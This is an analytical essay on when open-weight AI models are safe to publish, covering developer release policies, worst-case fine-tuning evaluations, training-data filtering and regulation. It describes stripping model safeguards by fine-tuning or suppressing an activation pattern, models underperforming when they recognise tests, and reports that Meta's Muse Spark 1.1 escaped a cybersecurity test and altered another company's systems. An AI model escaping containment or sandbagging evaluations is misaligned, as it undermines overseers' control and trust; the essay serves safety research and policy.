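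DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases, which should make it harder for staff with a launch deadline to soften an unfavorable result.

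But the committee is not independent of the company. Product and operations staff sit on it, and every permanent member works for a business with a public commitment to open weights. DeepSeek also offers hosted access, so it may benefit from keeping a strong model to itself. Its commercial interests could therefore favour either release or restriction, and the people who decide have a stake in the outcome. 刘 considers it uncertain whether AI companies will keep safety commitments they wrote themselves when these conflict with commercial interests.

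DeepSeek has promised that each model card, the document that accompanies a release, will confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, state which risks the evaluation covered, summarise the results and give the reasons for releasing the model. It has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models. For an L3 release, readers might learn that a margin existed but not how large it was or how DeepSeek estimated it.

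### Opening a model in stages

DeepSeek's tiers mostly determine whether to release the weights. Thinking Machines, which develops the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, treats openness as a matter of degree in its proposal *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. At each step, a developer picks "the most open option the evidence supports" and uses what it learns to choose the next step. The evidence has to cover both the model and the society that will receive it. A model too dangerous to publish this year may be acceptable later if defences have improved.

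A release might begin with hosted access for selected defenders, so that they can find and patch weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small group of organisations before making a model of that kind public. Similarly, security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately so that it can prepare a fix before attackers learn of it.

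The developer can then let vetted defenders fine-tune the model on its servers. In this hosted fine-tuning, users supply the data and control much of the training process, but the weights never leave the provider, which can still monitor use and cut off an account. Thinking Machines believes this captures most of the benefits of openness. It cites a model fine-tuned to find and repair software flaws by the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The company accepts that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access, because users can train a model to do harmful things. It has a commercial interest in this stage, since its platform, Tinker, is a hosted fine-tuning service.

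Vetted safety researchers would receive access to the model's internal workings. With ordinary hosted access, they can see only its inputs and outputs, and some important discoveries have needed more. Researchers studying open weights found that they could remove a model's refusals by suppressing a single pattern in its internal activity, and that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Controlled access could support similar work on models too dangerous to publish, though far fewer researchers would have it.

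The developer would give the general public monitored access before releasing any weights. It could then see how people try to misuse the model and give defenders time to prepare. This evidence is useful but probably understates the danger, because a criminal who knows that the provider is watching, and that the weights may be available in six months, has a good reason to wait. A period of hosted use with few incidents is therefore better evidence about careless misuse than about patient attackers.

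The developer should widen access only when the evidence supports it, so the stages do not follow a fixed timetable or automatically end in open weights. This puts much of the burden of proof on whoever wants to go further. But the stages also have to move quickly, because defenders gain little from practising on a model that attackers' tools have already surpassed. Thinking Machines also acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every extension of access to help them increases the number of people who could misuse the model.

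#### The first use of the scheme

Inkling was a fairly easy case because neither version was among the most capable models. The company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and concluded after internal, external and fine-tuning tests that this was unlikely. Beyond comparing capabilities, it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful skill easier to use.

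In practice, Thinking Machines began with nearly the same reference threshold as DeepSeek's L1. Its extra question about ease of use is an improvement, because a model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add risk if it is cheaper or easier to run. The company has not yet used the more distinctive parts of its scheme to decide a hard case, and it expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

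Thinking Machines plans to handle those harder cases partly by making general ability less dangerous. It suspects that some harmful skills don't emerge automatically as a model becomes more intelligent. In biology, for instance, much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific protocols, reagents and experimental results, which a model learns from particular documents. Filtering those documents out of the training data might therefore let a developer publish a very capable model that wouldn't help someone make a weapon.

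The company calls this an open question, with good reason. A model that reasons well enough might work out what its developer removed, and dangerous knowledge may be too close to ordinary science to separate cleanly. The approach looks more promising for biology than for hacking. Understanding and repairing complex software takes much of the skill needed to attack it, so a developer could not remove one ability without damaging the other.

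#### Stop conditions and readiness

Thinking Machines does not yet specify what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, how to allow for uncertainty, what should make the developer pause, or how to measure society's readiness. It plans to publish a more detailed framework, but until then the central phrase about evidence can be used to justify quite different decisions.

Suppose defenders with early access to a model find 1,000 serious software flaws and fix 900 of them within three months. Some people might take the 90% as proof that society is ready, while others might object that publishing the weights would help attackers find the remaining 100, any of which could let them into a hospital. A usable rule would set the standard beforehand, perhaps by requiring defenders to fix all the flaws in a list of essential systems. It would also specify what halts the process, such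 as a month in which defenders find new flaws faster than they fix old ones.

Biology would need a different measure of readiness. The proportion of synthetic DNA suppliers that check their orders might be a reasonable start, but a single supplier that doesn't check could undo much of the benefit. One number is therefore unlikely to capture readiness, and a developer that assesses it without outside help will be judging many defences it doesn't control or know well.

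### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

In a July 2025 proposal, Özcan and colleagues extend graded release beyond a single company. Openness would increase in proportion to demonstrated safety, under standards that developers share. The proposal assigns work to three groups. The first is developers, their funders and the platforms that distribute models. The second, evaluators and standard-setters, would define the risks and thresholds. The third, governments and public institutions, would put safeguards into practice and prepare society for misuse.

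The immediate priority is to find out what open-weight models can do in specific threat scenarios. Formal international standards would be ideal but take too long to write, so Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to develop thresholds and document their testing methods in the meantime. They suggest the "safety case" as a possible format, in which a developer makes a precise claim, presents evidence for it and explains why the evidence is sufficient. For example, a developer claiming that a model gives novices no significant help in growing a dangerous virus would have to show the results of trials with novices and explain why a hostile user with more time or a fine-tuned version of the model would do no better.

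A graded rule differs from a single cut-off in two ways. First, it can treat models with nearly equal scores alike. Under a cut-off of 75, a model that scores 74 can be released for download and one that scores 76 can't, although no test is likely to tell them apart reliably. Under a graded rule, both might go first to vetted researchers or monitored users while the developer gathers better evidence. Second, a graded rule takes the developer's precautions into account, so a model trained without hazardous biology data could qualify for wider access than an unfiltered one with the same general score.

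A single cut-off also lets a small developer find out early whether its model qualifies and plan accordingly, and it gives officials less room to favour one company over another. Adding tiers creates more boundaries to argue about.

Widening access to a model in stages still requires a firm threshold for publishing its weights, because only that last step is irreversible. The earlier stages provide better evidence for the yes-or-no decision.

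The case for shared standards is stronger. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on aggregate benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues take this as an example of one company withholding what another gives away. The comparison is imperfect because aggregate benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, and they acknowledge that the benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed criteria. But it shows that, without common tests, outsiders could not tell whether the two companies disagreed about acceptable risk or had built models with different dangers.

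Shared standards would still need institutions willing to write them. In 2025 Britain's institute was strongly committed to frontier safety work, Singapore's seemed more interested in particular applications, and the direction of the American one was uncertain. Özcan and colleagues therefore call on the institutes to cooperate, since a model approved in one country can be downloaded in all the others.

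### What other developers have disclosed

A published rule is of limited use if nobody can see whether the developer applies it. Meta had a safety framework when it released Llama 4 with open weights in 2025, but Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of the models against it, and the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. The French developer Mistral offered a framework for moderating users' inputs but no further capability tests. Input moderation does little for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the moderation. OpenAI went further by saying it would test its planned open-weight model against its own risk framework, and by July 2025 it had delayed the release over safety concerns. The decision was voluntary, and no outside body oversaw it.

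ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's document as China's first frontier risk policy designed specifically for open weights. If that is right, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI, which also publish weights, had not issued an equivalent by early December 2026. DeepSeek's restrictions do not bind its competitors, which continue to publish weights. Alibaba released a new open-weight model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, within a day of the policy's publication, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

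### How the three rules compare

| Proposal | What triggers restriction | Who decides | How a closed model could later open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Matching the best open model brings extra conditions; matching the hosted frontier closes the weights unless there is a documented safety margin | DeepSeek, with approval from its internal committee for L2 and L3 | A changed model or new analysis shows enough margin, or the frontier moves and the model falls into a lower tier |
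| Thinking Machines | Evidence about the model or society's defences does not support wider access | The developer | Defences improve, or new evidence lowers the estimate of risk |
| Özcan and colleagues | The developer has not demonstrated enough safety for that degree of openness | The developer, under shared standards that safety institutes help to write | The developer demonstrates that the risks are manageable |

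The last column matters most to anyone who accepts a restriction hoping it will be temporary. Suppose a company withholds a model because it is good at hacking, and a year later rival hosted models are far better at it but most hospitals and power companies have not patched their systems. DeepSeek's tiers would make the old model easier to publish, because it would no longer match the frontier. Thinking Machines' rule would give the company a reason to keep waiting, because those systems would still be exposed. Under the proposal by Özcan and colleagues, the rivals' progress would not be enough, and the company would also have to show that publishing its own model had become safe.

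## Whether a model can be shown to lie below the line

All three rules require a developer to estimate how dangerous a model is before anyone downloads it. Evaluators can test a hosted service as customers will use it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place, but for open weights they have to work out what a hostile user could turn the model into.

### Testing what an attacker could build

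Among potential misusers, Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who depend on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. Even an evaluator who worries mainly about novices has to assume a strong attacker, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and put the altered version online, where novices can download it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

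A safeguards-off test uses a version of the model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Evaluators can measure what that version can already do, or they can first train it in the dangerous skill, as a determined attacker would. Testing after this training, called a worst-case test, takes much more work but comes closer to measuring the highest capability the weights allow.

The share of dangerous requests that a model refuses is a poor substitute for either test. Developers of open-weight models had often reported this figure, but it describes only the version they released. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. Refusal rates are therefore least informative for the largest models.

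### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They produced a version that almost never refused dangerous requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using specialist data and a web browser. They trained another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

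The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3. The o3 comparison mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

One biology result shows why testers have to remove a model's refusals before measuring its capability. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it would not answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version stayed below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the researchers had built extra training data for that skill.

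Overall, the biology version scored close to o3. It was one point better on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by less than the test's margin of error.

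The hacking version improved very little. Its gain on professional-level competition challenges was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. They tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, based on these results, the company's internal safety advisory group concluded that even strong fine-tuning had not brought gpt-oss-120b to the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI also used the results to assess whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored the same or nearly the same.

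The study is fairly good evidence that the release added little risk. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look more capable by comparison than it was. That error makes their estimate of marginal risk more cautious. It is less reassuring about absolute risk, because the models already in circulation may have been more dangerous than their scores suggested.

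OpenAI had a fixed threshold for absolute risk, which a comparison with rivals doesn't provide, but it applied that threshold without outside oversight. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed appeared after the release, which supports OpenAI's decision to test such a version in advance.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

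A year later, Thinking Machines used a broader set of tests on Inkling and Inkling-Small, with a less demanding fine-tuning study. Its internal tests covered three areas:

- Dangerous knowledge and skills: what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings.
- General misuse: direct requests for harmful content, and harmful behaviour when the model could use tools.
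- Harmful content in several media: dangerous prompts paired with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound.

Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs of scheming, sabotage and the ability to tell when the model was being tested. None found capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open-weight models. Where they assessed safeguards, they did not find Inkling's to be meaningfully weaker.

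For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of weapons and hacking skills. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. But the company describes training the models only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. The Inkling study is therefore better evidence of what the models can already do when they don't refuse than of what a well-funded attacker could train them to do.

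Thinking Machines' account of the assessment gives conclusions but no scores, so readers cannot tell how close Inkling came to the models it was compared with. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than the ones American AI companies usually provide. The four outside testers make the assessment more independent than OpenAI's, but OpenAI published much more of the evidence.

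The conclusion about Inkling also covers only added risk. Thinking Machines reasoned that people could already download models of comparable or greater strength, and that defenders were already dealing with them. If those models were too dangerous to publish, Inkling might be too, and the assessment would not show it.

Measurement error can also hide a cumulative increase in risk. Suppose a test cannot distinguish between models that score less than four points apart, and each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last. After five releases, the best score has risen from 60 to 75 without any developer detecting an increase. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

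### Why the scores can be wrong

Evaluators may fail to get the best performance out of a model, a problem known as weak elicitation. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic supporting tools and did not train it on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. An attacker might do better on any of these, although few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's.

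Testing a model against every attack would take too many resources, and nobody yet knows which attacks a test can safely leave out. Casper and colleagues note that most research has looked at fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in other ways, such as merging it with another model. A safeguard that withstands one kind of change may fail against another, and even the fine-tuning settings can affect the result. Researchers have built two toolkits for such tests, but neither covers the full range of attacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour as an unsolved problem.

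Even a perfect test on the day of release could become outdated, because people build better software around the same weights. That software might let the model search more effectively or divide a long task among several copies. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning can raise a model well above its advertised performance. A developer can repeat its tests when new tools appear, but if the model is already public, the developer can use the results only to guide later releases and warn defenders.

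Tests also use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, since evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. A model can do well on a substitute without having the knowledge or skill it is meant to measure. On one widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Practice hacking challenges are simpler than attacks on real companies. Wallace and colleagues argue that a high score on their hacking tests does not prove that a model has reached the High level, but that a low score is strong evidence that it lacks essential skills. Such tests are therefore more useful for clearing weak models than for judging strong ones, provided the evaluators have tried hard enough to raise the score.

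Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model performs worse when it recognises a test, its score will be too low, and repeating the test will not correct the error. Training a model to score well, as OpenAI did, may help because it rewards good performance during testing.

### From measurement error to a safety margin

These errors do not simply cancel out. Random variation can make a score too high or too low, but weak elicitation, later tools and test recognition all tend to make a model look safer than it is. The safety margin has to cover both kinds of error:

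safety margin = expected underestimate + allowance for random error

Suppose a model is dangerous if its true capability is 75 or more on a 100-point scale, and test scores have a standard error of three points. If the random errors are normally distributed and the developer accepts a 5% chance that the model is over the line, the allowance for random error is about five points (1.645 × 3). Suppose also that skilled attackers could get four more points out of the model than the evaluators did, and that later tools will add another five.

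| What the developer allows for | Safety margin | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 5 | 70 |
| Random error and stronger attackers | 9 | 66 |
| Random error, stronger attackers and later tools | 14 | 61 |

A model that scores 65 passes if the developer ignores later tools and fails if the developer accounts for them. A company offering hosted access could reasonably ignore them, because it can retest the model as tools improve and withdraw it if necessary. This is one reason Tse and colleagues want a different margin for open weights. The highest passing score also depends on the chance of a mistake the developer accepts. If the developer accepted only a 1% chance, the allowance for random error would rise to seven points and the highest passing score would fall to 59.

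Evaluators can estimate the random error by repeating a test, but the other nine points in this example are guesses. OpenAI's results on hacking give some support to the four points for better elicitation, since none of its additional methods gained more, but they cover only the methods OpenAI tried on one model. If later tools added 15 points instead of five, a model that passed with a score of 61 would reach 80 once the four points from elicitation were included.

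A model that scores 30 stays well below the line even with a generous margin, so testing can support a presumption of release for models like it. For a model that scores 65, the decision depends mostly on how much hidden capability the developer assumes, and current methods cannot settle that. If the developer wrote down the assumption, outsiders could at least see what the decision depends on.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

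Developers can also try to reduce a model's dangerous capability to well below the threshold. Methods that suppress knowledge after training tend to fail because much of the knowledge remains in the weights. Casper and colleagues found that, when independent researchers attacked such safeguards, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a single adjustment of the weights. Filtering the original training data may work better, because a user would have to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than recover it.

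#### What "Deep Ignorance" found

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch with and without text on dangerous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a more selective version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those that seemed harmless, which reduced the share removed from that phase to about 5%. This two-stage filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

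The filtered models had much less knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. When given each possible answer without the alternatives, they scored no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. They then tried to add the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this, for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

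That is a large improvement, but still not a large barrier. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to get. The fairly harmless research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to develop, and a dangerous dataset might require scarce expertise. If so, filtering would be a better defence against amateurs than against well-funded groups.

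O'Brien and colleagues also tested how well filtered models could use information supplied to them. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding a safeguard after training blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The researchers argue that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help. This argument is reasonable for a single fact in an abstract, but weaker for a plan that combines information from dozens of papers. Evaluators should therefore test filtered models with relevant documents available.

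The experiment also had practical limits. The models were weaker than others of their size, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions but did not test whether anyone could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

#### Later results

The effect of filtering depends heavily on how it is done. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not undergone the same reduction, and found little difference in biology. Halving a body of text may leave most of its facts in the remaining text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the subject.

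Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) compared removing individual tokens from the training data with removing whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have measurable dangerous skills. In the largest model, token filtering reduced the ability to predict medical text as much as cutting the training computation to one seven-thousandth would have. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting it to about a thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for frontier models, although those are far larger than any in the study.

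In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a second defence. While training models of up to about one billion parameters on filtered text, they periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical documents. For the largest model, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo the protection, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text.

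The apparent conflict with the finding that filtered models could resist 300 million tokens of fine-tuning may come from what each study measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about a narrower subject. A model might learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns many facts from them. A claim that a safeguard survives a certain amount of fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers measured.

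Specialised biology models may be harder to protect. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers might still recover harmful capabilities, and that the model's internal activity could help predict a virus's virulence. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much protection the filtering provided, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without it.

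#### Why hacking is different

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data. Some hacking knowledge, such as the details of a particular software flaw, is like that, but much of hacking skill is reading code, using tools and persisting with a long task.

The gpt-oss study offers some evidence that general ability matters more for hacking than security knowledge does. The model's hacking attempts usually failed because of poor time management, trouble with tools or giving up too early on a promising approach, and rarely because of a lack of security knowledge. Developers are trying to fix these weaknesses because they also make a model worse at ordinary programming. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without training on any more text about it. Filtering training data might keep a more capable model below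 a biology threshold, but its hacking ability could still make it too dangerous to publish.

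## Who sets the threshold

Before a test result can be used to determine whether a developer may publish a model, someone has to choose the level of capability that counts as too dangerous and the safety margin to leave below it. That choice is partly technical, but it also requires a judgement about how much danger people should accept in return for cheaper and more widely available AI, which expertise in machine learning does not settle.

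### Developers, governments and standards bodies

Developers know their own models best, because they hold the weights and training records and their engineers know how to get the best performance out of the models. They can also act quickly, because a company can adopt a threshold as soon as its managers agree on one, as DeepSeek did with its tiers. But the threshold determines what the company may publish, so the managers are setting limits on their own business and can relax them when a launch is at stake. The people whom a dangerous model might harm have no say in the decision and nobody to appeal to.

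A government can bind every developer in its territory, and in a democracy it answers to voters and courts. It usually has fewer experts than the companies and has to ask them for access to their models, but it may still be able to do some of the testing. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an outlet of China's state broadcaster, argues that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so research institutes and government departments can do the testing themselves. This holds for standard tests, but less so for worst-case tests, which estimate how much a skilled attacker could raise a model's score. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss relied on training methods that few outsiders have.

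Governments have aims besides safety that a threshold can serve. They may want to protect a national industry or have something to bargain with in a trade dispute.

A standards body brings companies, researchers and officials together to agree on technical specifications. It can pool knowledge from rival developers, and no single company controls the result. But large companies can most easily afford to send staff to the meetings, and the work takes years. Europe's standards organisations missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for standards to support the EU's AI law. Those standards mostly cover products that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, and they should be easier to agree on than the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish.

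| Setter | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on its own models, limited on rivals' | Its own products are at stake | Weeks | To owners and customers |
| Government | Depends on its staff and access | May favour national companies or trade aims | Years for a law, much less for an executive rule | To voters and courts, if the process is public |
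| Standards body | Pools expertise from many companies | Large companies have the most seats | Usually years | To its members |

A standards body could specify how to test a model with its safeguards off, so that two laboratories testing the same model get similar scores. But neither a standards body nor a developer has a mandate to decide what chance of a disaster is acceptable. A public authority should make that decision, and it can use the standards body's test method and the developer's evidence to do so.

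### Whether incumbents could use a threshold against rivals

Suppose the best hosted model scores 90 on a test of dangerous capability and the best open-weight model scores 72. A company that sells hosted access would benefit from a threshold of 70. It would block the release of new open models as capable as the current best one, but it wouldn't restrict the company, which never publishes weights. An open-weight developer that expects its next model to score 78 would prefer a threshold of 80. The meaning of the scores is so uncertain that both could find experts who sincerely recommend the number they want. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the threshold alone whether it was chosen out of concern about risk or for profit.

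Open-weight advocates object to thresholds in general because, they argue, established companies will help write the rule and will use it to shut out cheaper competitors. A high fixed cost of compliance can have the same effect as a strict threshold. If compliance requires $5 million of testing, a company with $10 billion in revenue will hardly notice, while a start-up with $20 million will probably keep its model closed or not build it.

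The reply is that leaving the threshold to developers does not remove self-interest, because each developer picks the rule that suits it. For example, DeepSeek's lowest tier suits a company that publishes weights, while a company that publishes no weights can set a very strict rule without changing what it does.

I think both points are right, but the two arrangements go wrong in different ways.

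A developer that sets its own threshold too high endangers the public, but its rivals can still compete. If incumbents push a legal threshold too low, the law restricts models that may not be dangerous, leaving everyone else with higher prices and fewer suppliers. Because a legal threshold binds people who had no part in choosing it, whoever sets it should publish the reasons and provide a way to challenge them.

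It also helps if the rule burdens its supporters. Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, partly meets this condition because Anthropic would have to pass the tests too. A ban on publishing weights above some level would still place no burden on Anthropic.

Lobbying doesn't always favour closed models, as the American record shows.

### The United States

In July 2024, NTIA published a report that President Biden had requested in an October 2023 executive order. It considered whether to restrict the publication of weights, monitor the models, or leave developers alone and perhaps promote openness.

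Restriction could have meant a ban on wide distribution, export controls, mandatory staged release, or a requirement that an agency approve a model's licence before its weights were published. NTIA recognised that this might keep some biological models away from people who would misuse them. But if other countries kept publishing comparable models, the risk would remain whatever the United States did, and investment and talent might move abroad. Commenters also disagreed about whether the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held it does for source code.

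NTIA chose a monitoring policy, under which the government would not restrict open weights for the time being, but would collect and evaluate evidence of risks and prepare to act if the evidence justified restriction. Promoting openness through subsidies or government purchasing would have helped small businesses and academic researchers, but a hands-off policy would have made it harder for officials to anticipate dangers. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would require a lot of money and staff, that disclosure duties could burden small companies, and that a badly run programme could be expensive without reducing the risk much.

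#### The export rule of January 2025

Six months later the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mostly controlled the export of advanced chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies.

The licence requirement did not apply to published weights. It also did not apply to the weights of any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download something better. Suppose the best open-weight model scored 60 and a closed model above the compute limit scored 65. Exporting the closed model's weights would require a licence. If another developer then published a model that scored 70, the closed model would become exempt, although it was as capable as before.

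The framework set its threshold by reference to open-weight models but applied it to closed ones. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the framework. 玉渊谭天 contrasts the framework, which treated destinations differently according to their sensitivity, with China's emphasis on measurable properties of the technology.

#### The voluntary review of 2026

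By August 2026 the Trump administration had set up a voluntary safety review for frontier models. Its criteria were not public, but it apparently left out open-weight models (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). That would exempt both American models and Chinese ones such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. MacCarthy thinks the campaigners were right to oppose a ban but got more than they should have, because the freedom to publish a model should not exempt it from a safety review.

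Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped from a cybersecurity test because of a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If it did, the review would apparently not cover the new model, even though Meta would have less control over it than over a hosted one.

Defenders of the exclusion usually argue that reviewing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is not his best argument, since a provider can refuse to fine-tune a model on dangerous data or close the customer's account. A better answer is that the review could test the model with its safeguards off before release.

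American officials test open-weight models, but often after anyone can download them, which is too late to affect the release. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AISI, assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability.

MacCarthy also doubts that the review is really voluntary, because the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. If it is in effect mandatory, closed developers face an official threshold that outsiders can't examine, while open-weight developers face none. A company that thought the review unfair would have no published standard to appeal to.

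### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties. Providers of most general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build products on the model. Providers outside the EU also have to appoint a representative there. The Act lifts these duties for models under a free and open-source licence if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Open-source providers don't have to publish the training data, but they still have to publish a summary of it and adopt a copyright policy.

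An open-weight model qualifies only if its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not count if it limits use to research or excludes companies with many users.

The relief ends if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Publishing a model gives outsiders much of the information that its documentation would contain, so less paperwork is needed, but it does not make the model any less able to help with a cyberattack. Whether or not the weights are open, the provider of a model with systemic risk therefore has to test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protecting it against theft has little point, however, once anyone can download the weights.

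#### The compute presumption

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of that number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used all of its 405 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 used only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The presumption therefore covered the Llama model but not DeepSeek-V3, even though V3 did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

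This problem is less serious because the computation limit only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite reaching the limit, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the limit. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that they will. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for models planned for open release, because compliance is harder to ensure after release.

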